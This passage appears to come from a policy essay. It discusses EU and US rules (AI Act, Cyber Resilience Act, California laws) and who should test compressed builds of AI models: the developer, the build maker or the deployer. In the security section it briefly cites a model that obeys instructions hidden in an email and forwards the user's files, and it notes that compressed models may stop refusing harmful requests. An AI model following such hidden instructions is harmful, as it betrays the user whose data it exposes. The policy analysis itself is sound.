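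The rule most closely related to refusal is the ban on systems that produce abusive sexual images. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, prohibits supplying a system without adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it without significant technical changes. Its introduction lists refusal training among the possible safeguards and mentions open-source releases in explaining that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. A company that sells an offline image generator therefore can't rely on monitoring and needs safeguards that work on the device. The rule covers images, video, audio and similar material, so it does little about a chat model that explains how to make a poison.

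Broader duties will apply to the recruitment app, because the AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, such an app must be able to record events automatically. The app maker and the employer each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The employer also has to monitor the app and tell its maker about serious incidents, which the maker generally has to report to the authorities within 15 days. The laptop can stay offline for all of this, but the employer has to notice the problem, and someone has to analyse the logged rankings to find a bias.

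High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices must comply with the EU AI Act by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery, which includes many robots, to a separate law that should contain equivalent requirements by the same date. Systems already on the market, and new units of the same type, are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Those for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

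The app maker will also need a written agreement with the model's supplier that sets out the information and technical access the app maker needs. The Act waives this for free, open-source components but not for general-purpose models. If the file came from a volunteer's download page, it's unclear who would sign. When a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the Act requires the original provider to tell that company about known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider had ruled out such a use in advance.

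According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has so far enforced the rules mainly through technical discussions with developers, which it expected to intensify after August 2026.

### Security updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software, and most of its requirements start in December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers must already report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send the first warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, as TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* explains. A manufacturer that receives no information from its devices may learn of an attack late or never.

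The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates for a declared period, normally at least five years. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a commentary on draft guidance, notes that products sold before 11 December 2027 come under the Act only if someone substantially modifies them later.

A cybersecurity law does not clearly cover a model that stops refusing harmful requests after compression, because a model that gives a user a poison recipe has not obviously been hacked. If the model instead obeys instructions hidden in an email and forwards the user's files, that is much closer to an ordinary security flaw. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a software update can count as a substantial modification if it opens new routes of attack or materially changes the product's risks. Replacing a model with a smaller build could do either, and the manufacturer would have to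 test the build to find out.

### Rules in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on testing AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion weights would have to train on about 2,000 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

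Another California law, SB 243 of 2025, can apply to compressed models because it covers companion chatbots of any size. It requires operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An operator can't count those referrals if its chatbot runs offline and never sends anything back.

### Developer, build maker or deployer?

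Putting the duty on the developer would protect the most people with the fewest tests. The developer has the original model, its safety tests and staff who know what the model should refuse. SentinelLABS argues that responsibility has spread to thousands of homes and server rooms while everyone depends on models from a few laboratories, and calls this a "governance inversion". Each laboratory could test its models in the most popular formats and publish the approved files. But a laboratory can't test every build that other people make, and making it liable for all of them would discourage open releases.

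The build maker chooses the method, settings and calibration data, and may be the only person who knows them. A basic test is also quick. A laptop that writes 30 tokens per second can produce 750 replies of 200 tokens each in about 83 minutes, though judging them takes more time. But a volunteer who published 10,000 builds would need 19 months to generate the replies for all of them on that laptop. A legal duty to test might drive volunteers away, but requiring them to record how they made each file would take little effort and help everyone who tests it later.

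Hugging Face could ask for those records. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues that the company increasingly shapes how people find, document, convert and run open models. The company could, for example, display test results beside each file or rank tested builds higher in searches.

Only the deployer, whoever uses the model in a product or organisation, can test the exact combination of build, program, cache precision and filters that people will use. The deployer also knows the task. For the recruitment app, ranking candidates fairly matters more than refusing poison recipes, and neither the developer nor the volunteer would know to test the rankings. Small companies may lack the skill to run such tests, and most would need both the original model for comparison and advice from its developer.

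The final duty to test a product fits best with the company that sells the app, because earlier tests can't cover choices the company makes later. The company could ask the model's developer for reference results and whoever made the compressed build for a record of the settings. An employer with no technical staff can report odd results but can't reasonably be expected to audit a model.

This division doesn't help people who download a model for private use, since no company runs the model for them. Most of these users will probably run the build their program downloads by default, so testing default builds would protect more of them than a legal duty that nobody could enforce in their homes.
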